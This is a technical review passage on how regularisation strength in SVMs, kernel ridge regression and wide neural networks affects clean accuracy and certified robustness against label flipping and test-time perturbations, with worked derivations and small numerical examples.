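# Regularisation strength, certified robustness and clean accuracy in linear and kernel classifiers

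## What are hinge-loss and kernel classifiers, and what does a robustness certificate promise?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or images into digits. Support vector machines (SVMs) and similar methods learn the rule from labelled examples, and a setting called the regularisation strength controls how closely the rule fits them. This setting also affects how much an attacker can change the predictions by tampering with the inputs or the training labels, and whether anyone can prove a limit on the damage. Work on such proofs is called certified robustness. Nearly all of it can be explained with two classes, written +1 and −1. With more classes, a common approach is to train one two-class classifier per class and pick the class with the highest score.

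### Linear classifiers and the hinge loss

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of the input's features, and predicts the class from the sign of that score. The weights form the weight vector w. Many versions add a constant b, the bias term, which shifts the boundary between the classes away from the origin.

Training needs a measure of how badly a score fits a label. SVMs use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the true label. For a training point with label +1, a score of 2.5 costs nothing. A score of 0.4 has the right sign but still costs 0.6, and a score of −1 costs 2. The loss is zero only once the point sits on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. Training then looks for the weight vector that minimises

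½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)).

The first term, the norm penalty, keeps the weight vector w short. Points that score between −1 and +1 form a strip of width 2/‖w‖ around the boundary, so a shorter w gives a wider strip. C sets how much hinge loss counts relative to the norm penalty. A small C means strong regularisation, which keeps w short even when this leaves a good deal of hinge loss. Increasing C makes the classifier follow its training data more closely.

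Many papers put the weight on the penalty instead of the loss. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, write the general problem as (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the summed loss. Dividing the SVM objective by C shows that the two forms agree when λ = 1/C, so λ falls as C rises, and C = 0.01 and λ = 100 give the same classifier. The conversion can also include other factors. In the Python library scikit-learn, the documentation for *sklearn.linear_model.Ridge* equates its penalty weight with 1/(2C), because the penalty there lacks the ½. Averaging the loss over n training points instead of summing it also introduces a factor of n.

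### The dual problem and kernels

The SVM objective has an equivalent form, the dual problem, with one variable αᵢ per training point in place of one weight per feature. It minimises

−Σᵢ αᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ αᵢ αⱼ Qᵢⱼ, subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C for every i.

Here Q is the kernel matrix, a table of similarities between training points. For a linear classifier, Qᵢⱼ is the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ. The score of a test point t is f(t) = Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ, the sum of the training labels yᵢ, each weighted by its dual variable αᵢ and by the similarity Qₜᵢ between t and training point i.

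The optimality conditions relate each training point's α to its position relative to the margin. A point that scores beyond its margin gets α = 0 and contributes nothing to the classifier's scores. A point inside the margin or on the wrong side of the decision boundary gets the maximum, α = C. Only points exactly on the margin can take values in between. So C also caps each point's influence, since training point i contributes at most C·|Qₜᵢ| to the score of t.

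Two training points on a line illustrate the cap. One is at x = 1 with label +1 and the other is at x = −1 with label −1. The weight w then equals α₁ + α₂, and the dual objective reduces to −w + w²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. With C = 2, the classifier reaches that value and both points sit exactly on the margin. With C = 0.1, the two dual variables can add up to only 0.2, so w = 0.2 and each point has a hinge loss of 0.8. Both dual variables then equal C, as they do in the small-C regime whatever the training labels are. With C = 2, α could be (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1), and w would be 1 either way. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that the dual variables need not be unique, but the prediction is.

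The dual uses the data only through Q, so Q can be built from other measures of similarity. The Gaussian kernel defines the similarity of two inputs as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), where σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, the similarity is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and about 0.01 at three. Suppose a test point has one positive neighbour at distance 1 and three negative ones at distance 2, all with equal dual variables. The positive neighbour's similarity is 0.61 and the negative neighbours' similarities sum to 0.41, so the classifier predicts +1.

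With a Gaussian kernel, the classifier is still linear, but in an infinite-dimensional feature space, so its boundary in the original space can curve. The features themselves never have to be computed. The norm penalty now applies to the function norm, which replaces the length of the weight vector and whose square is the double sum in the dual problem. Regularisation strength still matters for a classifier this flexible. Steinwart (2002) proved that an SVM with the Gaussian kernel approaches the lowest achievable error as its training set grows, provided that the regularisation parameter changes at a suitable rate with the size of the set.

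The certificates for flipped labels use an SVM without a bias term b. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) omit it in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, following Chen and colleagues, and Sabanayagam and colleagues do the same. This simplifies the problem considerably, because a bias term would add the constraint Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ = 0 to the dual, and every flipped label would then change which values of the dual variables are allowed. Computing b can also be a problem. The usual method needs a training point whose dual variable lies strictly between 0 and C, and Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999) showed in *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy* that some training problems have optimal solutions with no such point.

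Leaving out the bias is reasonable. Huang and Kecman, in *Bias Term b in SVMs Again*, list the model without it as one of two options for positive definite kernels such as the Gaussian. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2011), in *Training SVMs Without Offset*, found that their training algorithm for this model needs significantly fewer iterations. Adding a constant feature of 1 to every input restores the bias, but the norm penalty then includes b.

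Kernel ridge regression replaces the hinge loss with the squared error (y − f(x))² and weights the squared function norm by a ridge parameter λ. Its score for a test point t has the closed form Qₜ(Q + λI)⁻¹y, where Qₜ holds the similarities between t and the training points, I is the identity matrix and y is the vector of training labels.

Very wide neural networks behave almost like kernel classifiers when trained. Close to its random starting weights, a network's output is roughly the starting output plus the gradient of the output times the change in the weights. This approximation is a linear classifier with gradients as features, and its kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), is the inner product of two inputs' gradients. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) explained in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the curvature of the output, as a function of the weights, shrinks like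 1/√width while the gradient keeps its size. Within any fixed distance of the start, a wider network is therefore closer to linear in its weights. This fails if the output layer is non-linear, and generally also if a narrow layer lies between the wide ones. Chen and colleagues then showed that an infinitely wide network, trained on the hinge loss with a norm penalty on its last layer, reaches the same solution as an SVM with the NTK as its kernel; the squared loss leads to kernel ridge regression. At finite width the match is only approximate. Gosch and colleagues found that the gap between the two outputs is of order ln(width)/√width, with a probability that tends to 1 as the network widens. Up to an unknown constant factor, that is about 0.09 at a width of 10,000 and 0.014 at a million.

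### Two attacks

A test-time perturbation changes the input but not the trained classifier. For example, someone might alter a scan of a handwritten 7 so slightly that a person still reads a 7, but the classifier classifies it as a 1. The altered input must stay within a distance δ of the original, and δ is called the budget. The distance can be the Euclidean length of the change or the largest change to any single pixel, and a budget means little unless the distance measure is also given.

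Label flipping happens before training. For example, if a spam filter learns from users' reports, an attacker with a few accounts can report twenty spam messages as legitimate. The filter then trains on the same messages with the wrong labels. The attacker's budget is the number r of labels they may flip. It can also be given as a fraction of the training set, rounded down, so 5% of 20 labels is one flip.

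Sabanayagam and colleagues computed the worst single label flip for a graph neural network (a network that classifies the nodes of a graph) trained on the Karate Club network, a small social graph with very few labels, and found that it could cut accuracy by 50%. We should not expect one flip in 50,000 labels to do the same, but the result shows why the average effect of random label errors is a poor guide to the damage an attacker can do by choosing which label to flip.

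At test time the classifier is fixed, so a proof has to cover only one known function in a small region around one input. After a label flip the classifier is retrained, and the proof has to cover every possible set of labels, since each can produce a different function. With 20 labels and up to four flips, there are 6,195 altered training sets. With 1,000 labels and exactly ten flips, there are more than 10²³.

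Attackers can also alter the inputs of training points, the threat that Gosch and colleagues address. A certificate against label flips does not cover such changes.

### Certificates and how to count them

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Without one, a defence has been shown to work only against the attacks people have tried. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how training against simple one-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, which led to further defences that were broken in turn.

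Most certificates for SVMs are based on minimising the test point's score over all allowed attacks, with the score signed so that the current prediction counts as positive. An exact certificate finds the true minimum. If it is positive, no allowed attack can change the prediction; if it is negative, the attack that produces it succeeds. An incomplete certificate computes only a lower bound on the minimum. A positive bound still proves that the prediction is robust, but a negative bound could mean either that the prediction is fragile or that the bound is too loose.

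The certified radius is the largest budget for which the proof holds. For label flips, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the largest number of flips up to which the prediction stays the same, one less than the smallest number that can change it. An exact certificate finds this radius, while an incomplete one gives a lower bound on it.

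Clean accuracy is the share of test points that the classifier gets right when nobody has attacked anything. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share that it gets right and whose certified radius is at least that budget. Five invented test points, with exact radii in label flips, show the counting:

| Test point | True label | Prediction | Certified radius | Counts at 0 flips | Counts at 1 flip | Counts at 3 flips |
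|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 5 | no | no | no |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Accuracy | | | | 80% (clean) | 60% | 40% |

Point 4 never counts, despite its large radius, because its certified prediction is wrong. Some results use the certified ratio instead, which ignores correctness and would be 80% for this classifier at one flip. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also report median certified robustness, the number of flips that half of the correctly classified points can withstand. Here it is 3, because those points have radii 7, 3, 1 and 0.

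Now suppose an incomplete certificate reported a radius of 1 for point 2. Certified accuracy at three flips would drop from 40% to 20%, although the classifier had not changed. Sabanayagam and colleagues warn that this makes models difficult to compare, since the same method can be tight for one model and loose for another. The same problem affects comparisons between regularisation strengths. If certified accuracy rises as C falls, an exact certificate shows that the classifier itself improved, whereas with an incomplete one the classifier may only have become easier to certify.

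Counting point by point also overstates the attacker's power, because it allows a different choice of flips for every test point, whereas the classifier trains once on one set of labels. A collective certificate instead counts how many predictions are guaranteed to stay the same under any single choice of flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues compared the two on a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation graph with 20 labelled nodes, allowing four flips. The point-by-point certificate could guarantee no predictions for any graph network they tested, while the collective one guaranteed between 38% and 46% on average, depending on the network.

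### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues point out that, for test-time attacks, the radius measures the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, so an input that an attacker has already altered can also have a large radius. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is certifiably robust everywhere. Similarly, a classifier that ignores its training labels is useless, yet no number of label flips can change its predictions. Certified accuracy counts only predictions that are both correct and certifiably stable, so it is the figure to check when someone reports that a setting has made a classifier more robust.

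An attacker may also exceed the budget, and a certificate for ten flips guarantees nothing against eleven. For perturbed inputs, the choice of distance matters as much as the size of the radius. A Euclidean radius r on a 784-pixel image covers an equal change to every pixel only up to r/28 per pixel, because the square root of 784 is 28. Rotating the image slightly may move it far outside the radius while looking harmless to a person. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates today may amount to "more security theater than actual security". That is a fair worry about deployed products, but it matters less when comparing regularisation strengths, because every classifier in the comparison faces the same stated attack.

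Neural networks have one more gap, because the proof concerns the kernel classifier, whose output differs slightly from the real network's. If the worst attack leaves the kernel classifier's score closer to zero than that difference, the real network's prediction might still change. Nobody can currently check this for a particular network because, as Sabanayagam and colleagues note, the literature gives the rate at which the difference shrinks as the network widens, but not the constants. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of order ln(width)/(λ√width), where λ is the regularisation strength, so a larger λ brings the network and the kernel classifier closer together. However, their proof assumes a smooth loss, and the hinge loss has a kink where the margin equals 1.

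## What does the regularisation strength do to the trained classifier?

When C is large, a few training points near the margin determine an SVM's decision boundary. As C falls, more dual variables reach their upper limit, C. Below a threshold that depends only on the kernel matrix, they all equal C, whatever the training labels. Lowering C further shrinks the scores without moving the boundary.

### From large C to small C

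If some weight vector classifies every training point correctly, a large enough C gives the separating boundary with the widest margin, and no training point has any hinge loss. Points beyond the margin have α = 0, so deleting them and retraining would give the same classifier. If the classes overlap, a large enough C gives the smallest possible total hinge loss, and the widest margin among the solutions that achieve it.

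Lowering C shortens w and widens the strip around the boundary, so training points that were outside the strip end up inside it. The α of such a point changes continuously from 0 to C, so the point stays exactly on the edge of the strip over a range of C values before moving inside.

Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004), in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, turned this into an algorithm that finds the solution for every C with about as much computation as fitting one SVM. It goes in the other direction, from strong regularisation to weak. The set of margin points changes only at events, when a margin point's α reaches 0 or C or another point reaches the margin. Between events, every margin point must keep a score of exactly +1 or −1. That gives one linear equation per margin point, plus one for the bias term if there is one, and solving these equations gives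 the rate at which each α changes with C. The α values and the weights are therefore linear in C between events, so the algorithm only has to find where the events are.

Hastie and colleagues computed the whole path for 200 points from two overlapping classes, using a Gaussian kernel, in 632 steps and 1.44 seconds. The standard package LIBSVM took 9.28 seconds to solve the same problem at ten values of C. In their experience the number of events was a small multiple of the number of training points, but they had no proof of this, and it is false in general. Gärtner, Jaggi and Maria (2009), in *An Exponential Lower Bound on the Complexity of Regularization Paths*, constructed n training points that produce on the order of 2^(n/2) different sets of support vectors (the points with α above 0) as C changes.

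The best regularisation strength also depended on the width of the kernel. In the same 200-point problem, the strongest regularisation gave the lowest test error with the narrowest of four Gaussian kernels, and the weakest gave the lowest with the widest. At the weakest regularisation, the SVM with the widest kernel still misclassified 33 training points, while the one with the narrowest misclassified none. A Gaussian kernel can in theory separate any set of distinct points, but the widest kernel's 200 × 200 matrix had only 76 singular values above 10⁻¹², so most of its infinite-dimensional feature space was numerically inaccessible.

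### The whole path for four points

Four points in the plane are enough to show every stage. Take a linear kernel and no bias term, with (2,0) and (1,1) labelled + and with (1,−1) and (−1,0) labelled −. Solving the dual problem by hand gives the complete path:

| C | Weights w | α of (2,0) | α of (1,1) | α of (1,−1) | α of (−1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | ((C−1)/2, (C+1)/2) | 0 | 0 | (C+1)/2 | C |
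| 3/2 to 2 | (1/2, 3/2) | 1 − C/2 | 0 | 3/2 | C |
| 1/2 to 3/2 | (1/2, C) | 1/4 | 0 | C | C |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | C/2 | 1/2 − C | C | C |
| 1/6 to 1/4 | (1/2, 2C) | 1/4 − C/2 | C | C | C |
| up to 1/6 | (3C, 2C) | C | C | C | C |

When C is 3 or more, the weights are (1,2) and the four scores are 2, 3, −1 and −1, so all four points are classified correctly. The two negative points lie on the margin and alone determine the boundary.

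At the bottom of the table, the weights point along (3,2). The point (1,−1) scores 3C − 2C = C, which is positive, so the classifier misclassifies it. The error is caused by (2,0), which is twice as far from the origin as (−1,0) and, with equal dual variables, pulls the weights strongly towards the horizontal axis. At large C, (2,0) was well beyond the margin and had no effect on the weights.

As C falls, the mistake appears well before all the dual variables are equal. The score of (1,−1) is negative for C above 1/2, 0 from 1/2 down to 1/4, and positive below that. The influence of an individual point can both rise and fall as C decreases. The α of (2,0) rises from 0 to 1/4, drops to 1/8, climbs to 1/6 and then shrinks together with C. But in this example the number of points at the upper limit never decreases as C falls, and it reaches four at C = 1/6.

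### The threshold theorem

The last row of the table holds for one particular labelling. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved a version that covers every labelling at once, for an SVM without a bias term. If

C · maxᵢ Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| ≤ 1,

then αᵢ = C for every training point i, for all 2ⁿ ways of labelling the n points. To check the condition, add up the absolute values in each row of the kernel matrix and take the largest total. The threshold is 1 divided by that total.

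The proof looks at the slope of the dual objective. Differentiating −Σᵢ αᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ αᵢ αⱼ Qᵢⱼ with respect to one dual variable αᵢ gives

Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ αⱼ Qᵢⱼ − 1.

The factor ½ disappears because αᵢ appears in the double sum twice, once through i and once through j. The slope is therefore yᵢ·f(xᵢ) − 1, which is negative exactly when point i's margin, yᵢ·f(xᵢ), is below 1.

Next, bound the sum. The product yᵢyⱼ is either +1 or −1, so the term for j is at most αⱼ|Qᵢⱼ|. The labels drop out of the argument at this step. Since αⱼ is at most C, the term is also at most C|Qᵢⱼ|, and the slope is at most

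C · Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| − 1.

The condition in the theorem makes this zero or negative for every i throughout the allowed region, where each dual variable αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Raising any αᵢ therefore never increases the objective. Since the dual is a minimisation problem, setting every αᵢ to C gives a minimum.

It is also the only minimum, provided that no training point has zero similarity to itself. If some αᵢ is below C, its own term in the sum, αᵢQᵢᵢ, is strictly less than C·Qᵢᵢ. The slope is then strictly negative, so raising αᵢ improves the objective and the solution cannot be optimal.

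A weaker condition suffices when the labels are known and fixed. There is no need to bound the slope everywhere, because the dual problem is convex. It is enough to check the slopes at the one point where every dual variable equals C. If none of them is positive there, lowering any α would not help and raising one is not allowed, so the point is optimal. The condition becomes

C · maxᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ Qᵢⱼ ≤ 1.

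In other words, the classifier with every α equal to C must not put any training point beyond its margin.

For the four points, the absolute row sums are 10, 5, 5 and 5, so the threshold that holds for every labelling is C = 1/10. The signed sums for the given labels are 6, 5, −1 and 3. The largest is 6, so the threshold for these labels is C = 1/6, as in the table.

When C is between 1/10 and 1/6, flipping one label can stop the dual variables from all being equal to C. If (1,−1) is relabelled as positive, the signed sum for (2,0) rises from 6 to 10. At C = 0.15, with all dual variables at C, that point would then score 1.5, which is beyond its margin, so its α has to drop. A proof about label flipping therefore cannot rely on the condition for the clean labels alone. The label-free threshold is also the largest that works for every labelling. Suppose each training point is given the sign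 of its entry in the row with the largest absolute sum. Every term in that row then counts as positive, so the signed sum equals the absolute one, and the result fails for that labelling at any larger C.

The threshold below which C counts as small depends on the scale of the kernel. Doubling every feature multiplies a linear kernel's entries by four and divides the threshold by four. With a Gaussian kernel, each row contains a 1 on the diagonal and other entries between 0 and 1, so the threshold for n points lies between 1/n and 1. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a neural tangent kernel on features from a pretrained network and found a threshold of order 100, so even C = 10 was in the small-C regime. It is therefore hard to tell whether a given C is small without computing the kernel's row sums.

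### The kernel-mean classifier

Once every dual variable equals C, the score of a test point t is

f(t) = C · Σᵢ yᵢ Qₜᵢ.

C is now a positive factor in front of the whole sum, so it cannot affect the sign. The result is the kernel-mean classifier, which adds up the training labels, each weighted by how similar its training point is to the test point. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe it as a weighted nearest-neighbour model. Their cross-validation accuracy stays flat until C passes the threshold.

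Every training point is now a support vector, so a classifier with a non-linear kernel has to keep the entire training set to make predictions. With a linear kernel, it needs only the weight vector, which is C times the difference between the sum of the positive points and the sum of the negative ones.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, call this classifier equivalent to a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose average point is closer. That is true of the direction of the weights when the classes are equal in size, but the position of the boundary can differ. In the four-point example the class averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), and the difference between them points along (3,2), as expected. A nearest-centroid classifier would put its boundary halfway between the averages and classify all four points correctly.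 The kernel-mean classifier's boundary has to pass through the origin, and (1,−1) falls on the wrong side.

In this example, strong regularisation finds a usable direction, and the missing threshold causes the error. The scores of the four points along (3,2) are 6, 5, 1 and −3, so any cut-off between 1 and 5 separates the classes. van Rooyen and colleagues suggest tuning such a cut-off on held-out data. However, an attacker who can flip the labels used to set the cut-off can also move the cut-off.

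### Ridge regression and other losses

Kernel ridge regression, with its score Qₜ(Q + λI)⁻¹y, tends to the same classifier as the ridge parameter λ grows. When λ is larger than the largest eigenvalue of Q, the inverse expands into a series:

(Q + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)·(I − Q/λ + Q²/λ² − …).

The first term is (1/λ)·Qₜy, the kernel-mean score divided by λ. The next term is smaller by another factor of λ, so for large λ the first term determines the sign, unless the kernel-mean score is exactly zero. The largest eigenvalue is at most the largest absolute row sum, so the series converges whenever λ exceeds this row sum, which also sets the SVM threshold.

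For the four points, the ridge weights are (3/(7+λ), 2/(2+λ)). With λ near 0 they are about (0.43, 1), and the classifier gets all four points right. At λ = 8 both weights equal 0.2 and (1,−1) lies on the boundary. For larger λ the classifier misclassifies that point, and the ratio of the first weight to the second rises towards 3/2, reaching 1.43 at λ = 100.

The SVM reaches the kernel-mean classifier at a finite C, whereas ridge regression in general only approaches it. At every λ, the ridge score is a weighted sum of the training labels with fixed weights, because (Q + λI)⁻¹ does not involve the labels. The fast certificate against label flips depends on this property, which an SVM is guaranteed to have only when C is below its threshold.

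Both methods reach the same classifier because of how their losses behave near a score of zero. Without its cut-off at zero, the hinge loss becomes 1 − y·f(x), which van Rooyen and colleagues call the unhinged loss. This loss falls without limit as a correct score grows, so it needs a norm penalty to have a finite solution. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and the loss averaged over the training set, the solution is 1/λ times the average of each point's features multiplied by its label. This is the kernel-mean classifier again, and here λ affects only the size of the scores, so it doesn't need tuning.

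The hinge and unhinged losses differ only for scores beyond the margin. Van Rooyen and colleagues use this to prove that minimising either loss gives the same solution when regularisation is strong. The SVM's weight vector has length at most 1/√λ, so if every input's feature vector has length at most R, every score has magnitude at most R/√λ. When λ is at least R², every score lies between −1 and +1, where the two losses are identical.

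Their λ multiplies the penalty and their loss is averaged, so λ corresponds to 1/(nC) and their condition becomes C ≤ 1/(nR²). For the four points, n = 4 and R = 2, so this threshold is 1/16, compared with 1/10 from the row sums. The row-sum threshold is never stricter than theirs, because no entry of Q exceeds R² in absolute value.

The same authors extend the result to smooth losses such as the one in logistic regression. Under strong regularisation all scores are close to zero, where a smooth loss is almost linear, so the direction of the weights converges to that of the kernel-mean classifier. The hinge loss is exactly linear up to the margin, so the SVM reaches this direction at a finite value of C. The squared loss is also nearly linear near zero, since (1 − y·f(x))² = 1 − 2y·f(x) + f(x)² and the last term is negligible when f(x) is small.

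### Random label noise

van Rooyen and colleagues were interested in the unhinged loss because of what it does when labels are wrong at random. Suppose that each training label flips independently with probability ρ, where ρ is below one half. The expected value of a label then shrinks from y to (1 − 2ρ)y. The kernel-mean score is a sum of labels with fixed weights, so its expected value shrinks by the same factor and its sign stays the same. With 30% of the labels flipped, the expected score is 40% of the original. In a finite training set the actual score varies around that value, and points with scores near zero can still change class.

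A lightly regularised SVM is not protected against label noise. Long and Servedio constructed a linearly separable problem on which any amount of random label noise ruins a linear classifier trained with any of a broad family of convex losses. Van Rooyen and colleagues drew 800 training points from a version of this problem and repeated the experiment 125 times, with almost no regularisation. The hinge loss gave an average error of 15% when 10% of the labels were flipped and 42% when 40% were flipped. The unhinged loss made no errors at either noise level, but its average error rose to 34% at 49% noise.

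This in effect compares the two ends of the regularisation path, because an SVM with a small enough C produces the unhinged solution. The unhinged loss is less affected by wrong labels because it rewards large correct scores as well as penalising large wrong ones. If a point with a large score has some wrongly labelled copies, the reward from the correctly labelled copies can offset the penalty from the others. The hinge loss gives no extra reward for correct scores beyond the margin. Results were more mixed on ordinary data, and on one of the four datasets shown the unhinged loss had an error of 19% without any noise, against 5% for the hinge loss.

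None of this covers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In the four-point example, the training points contribute 4, 2, −2 and 2 to the kernel-mean score of a test point at (2,0), for a total of 6 (leaving out the factor C). If each label flips with probability 25%, the expected score is still positive, at 3. But an attacker who flips the label of the training point at (2,0) subtracts 8 and changes the prediction. No other single flip would change it. Strong regularisation limits how much each label can contribute, but whether that limit is low enough to protect the prediction must be checked for each test point.

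### Why a bias term breaks the theorem

With an ordinary bias term b, which the norm penalty leaves out, the dual variables must also satisfy Σᵢ yᵢαᵢ = 0, so they can all equal C only when the classes are equal in size. With three positive points and one negative, the three positive dual variables must sum to the negative one, which is at most C. They therefore cannot all be at the limit, and how they share the total depends on the data. Hastie and colleagues encounter the same problem at the strongly regularised end of their path, where they can write down the starting point directly if the classes are equal in size but otherwise have to solve a quadratic program to find it.

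A balanced training set does not solve this problem for label flipping, because the attack unbalances the classes. If a set has ten positive and ten negative labels, flipping one leaves eleven in one class and nine in the other.

As C approaches zero, w shrinks to zero but b does not, because the regulariser does not penalise b. If there are more positive points than negative ones, the total hinge loss falls as b rises, until b is close to +1. For small enough C, the classifier therefore predicts the larger class for every input.

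Bedo, Sanderson and Kowalczyk, in *An efficient alternative to SVM based recursive feature elimination*, proved that most forms of SVM and ridge regression, rescaled by 1/C, converge to a centroid classifier as C goes to zero. According to van Rooyen and colleagues, the same work showed that the limit depends on the data distribution when the bias is unpenalised. If the norm penalty includes the bias, the equivalence with the unhinged loss still holds.

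The threshold theorem also holds with a penalised bias, because penalising the bias is equivalent to adding a constant feature of 1 to every input. With a linear kernel, this adds 1 to every entry of Q. For the four points, the largest absolute row sum rises from 10 to 12, so the threshold drops from 1/10 to 1/12. In the small-C regime, the bias is C times the difference between the class sizes. Each class has two points, so the bias is zero and (1,−1) stays on the wrong side.

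## Does stronger regularisation make a linear classifier harder to fool at test time?

For a linear classifier, the exact certified radius of an input is its distance to the decision boundary. Stronger regularisation shortens the weight vector w, so the score changes more slowly as the input moves. But it also shrinks the scores, so the distance can grow, shrink or stay the same.

### The exact certificate

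Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation u to an input x. The score changes by w·u. The largest value of w·u over all perturbations of size 1 is called the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, and it depends on how the budget measures size. With a budget of δ, the attacker can move the score by up to δ‖w‖* and no further. The prediction is safe as long as this is less than the score's distance from zero, so the certified radius is

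|w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

The certificate is exact because some perturbation always reaches the limit. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) lists the worst perturbation for the three usual measures of size:

| Budget limits | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) | Euclidean length of w | straight towards the boundary |
| largest change to any feature (ℓ∞) | sum of the absolute weights (ℓ1) | every feature changes by δ |
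| sum of the changes (ℓ1) | largest absolute weight (ℓ∞) | the whole budget goes on one feature |

A linear classifier with weights (1,2) gives the input (2,0) a score of 2. The input's ℓ2 radius is 2/√5, or about 0.89. Its ℓ∞ radius is 2/3, because subtracting 2/3 from both features gives (4/3, −2/3), which scores zero.

Once the score and the norm are known, computing the certificate takes one division, whatever the value of C. With several classes, the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score is divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two weight vectors, and the smallest result is the radius. If inputs have to stay within limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the nearest point on the boundary may fall outside them. The formula then underestimates the true radius, so the certificate still holds.

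### When a norm penalty equals protection against shifted data

The best-known argument that regularisation brings robustness comes from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. They considered an adversary who shifts the training points before the classifier sees them. The adversary has one budget c for the whole training set and can divide it among the points in any way. If no linear classifier separates the training data, two problems have the same solutions. One is ordinary training with a norm penalty, which minimises

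c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)).

The other has no penalty, and minimises the worst case of

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ + uᵢ)) over all shifts uᵢ with Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖ ≤ c.

For a fixed classifier, the proof bounds how much loss the adversary can add. Shifting point i by uᵢ lowers its margin by at most ‖uᵢ‖·‖w‖*, and the hinge loss rises by no more than the margin falls. With a total budget of c, the adversary can therefore add at most c‖w‖*. If the data are non-separable, every classifier misclassifies some training point. That point is already on the sloping part of the hinge, so its loss rises by as much as its margin falls, and the adversary can add exactly c‖w‖* by using the whole budget on it. The robust and regularised objectives are then equal for every classifier, so they have the same minimum.

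With separable data, the adversary may be unable to use its whole budget to raise the loss. The weights (2,4) classify the four points of the earlier example correctly, with margins of 4, 6, 2 and 2. A total shift of 0.1 can lower a margin by at most 0.45, so every margin stays above 1 and the worst-case loss is zero. The penalty would still be 0.45, so in such cases the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case. Xu and colleagues note that this can happen with a Gaussian kernel, which always makes the training data separable in its feature space.

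The theorem also uses the norm of w, whereas an SVM penalises half its square. Xu and colleagues point out that the two versions are equivalent up to a change in the trade-off parameter. Comparing their optimality conditions gives the conversion for the Euclidean norm: an SVM trained with a given C also solves the norm-penalised problem with

c = ‖w‖/C,

where w is the trained weight vector. The budget that corresponds to a given C therefore depends on the data, and it is only known after training.

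### One shared budget, or one for each point

A test-time attacker usually has no shared budget. Someone who can alter one image by δ can alter the next one by δ too. The closer match in training is an adversary who can shift every point by up to ε. As *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives, the worst-case hinge loss of a single point is then

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε‖w‖*).

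The derivation takes one step. The adversary can lower y·f(x) by at most ε‖w‖*, and the hinge loss is largest when y·f(x) is lowest.

Here the norm is inside the maximum, so a point whose margin exceeds 1 + ε‖w‖* adds nothing to the total. The norm term acts as an ordinary penalty, with weight nε for n training points, only if no point's margin exceeds this threshold. Otherwise the penalty's weight depends on how many points the adversary can push inside the margin, which changes with w.

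The per-point loss is also directly related to the certificate, since it is below 1 exactly when the point's certified radius is larger than ε. If d is the point's distance to the boundary, counted as negative when the classifier gets the point wrong, the loss is max(0, 1 − ‖w‖*·(d − ε)). Minimising it pushes points at least ε away from the boundary. The shared-budget loss has no such target for each point.

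With 1,000 training points and a shared budget of 5, an even split allows each point to move by only 0.005. Separate budgets that cover every attack in the shared set would have to allow 5 for each point, or 5,000 in total. Xu and colleagues call separate budgets overly conservative for this reason. Their criticism is fair if the disturbance is measurement noise, which rarely pushes every point in its worst direction at once, but it is weaker if an attacker can choose a new perturbation for every input.

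Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, tested the link between uncertainty and regularisation with separate budgets. They replaced an SVM's norm penalty with a requirement to allow for uncertainty in each training point. Their uncertainty sets, whose size depends on a parameter τ, include only positive feature values and define changes relative to each feature's recorded value. They used 100 samples from the Wine Quality dataset, half for training and half for testing. Raising τ changed the optimal value and test accuracy in much the same way as lowering C in an ordinary SVM.

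Data uncertainty can therefore replace an explicit penalty even outside the exact conditions of the theorem. But the test set had only 50 wines, so a single wine changes the accuracy by two percentage points. Tanaka and colleagues also tested both classifiers only on unattacked data and did not measure any distances to the boundary, so the experiment does not show whether a larger τ or a smaller C increases the certified radius.

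### Does a smaller C give larger radii?

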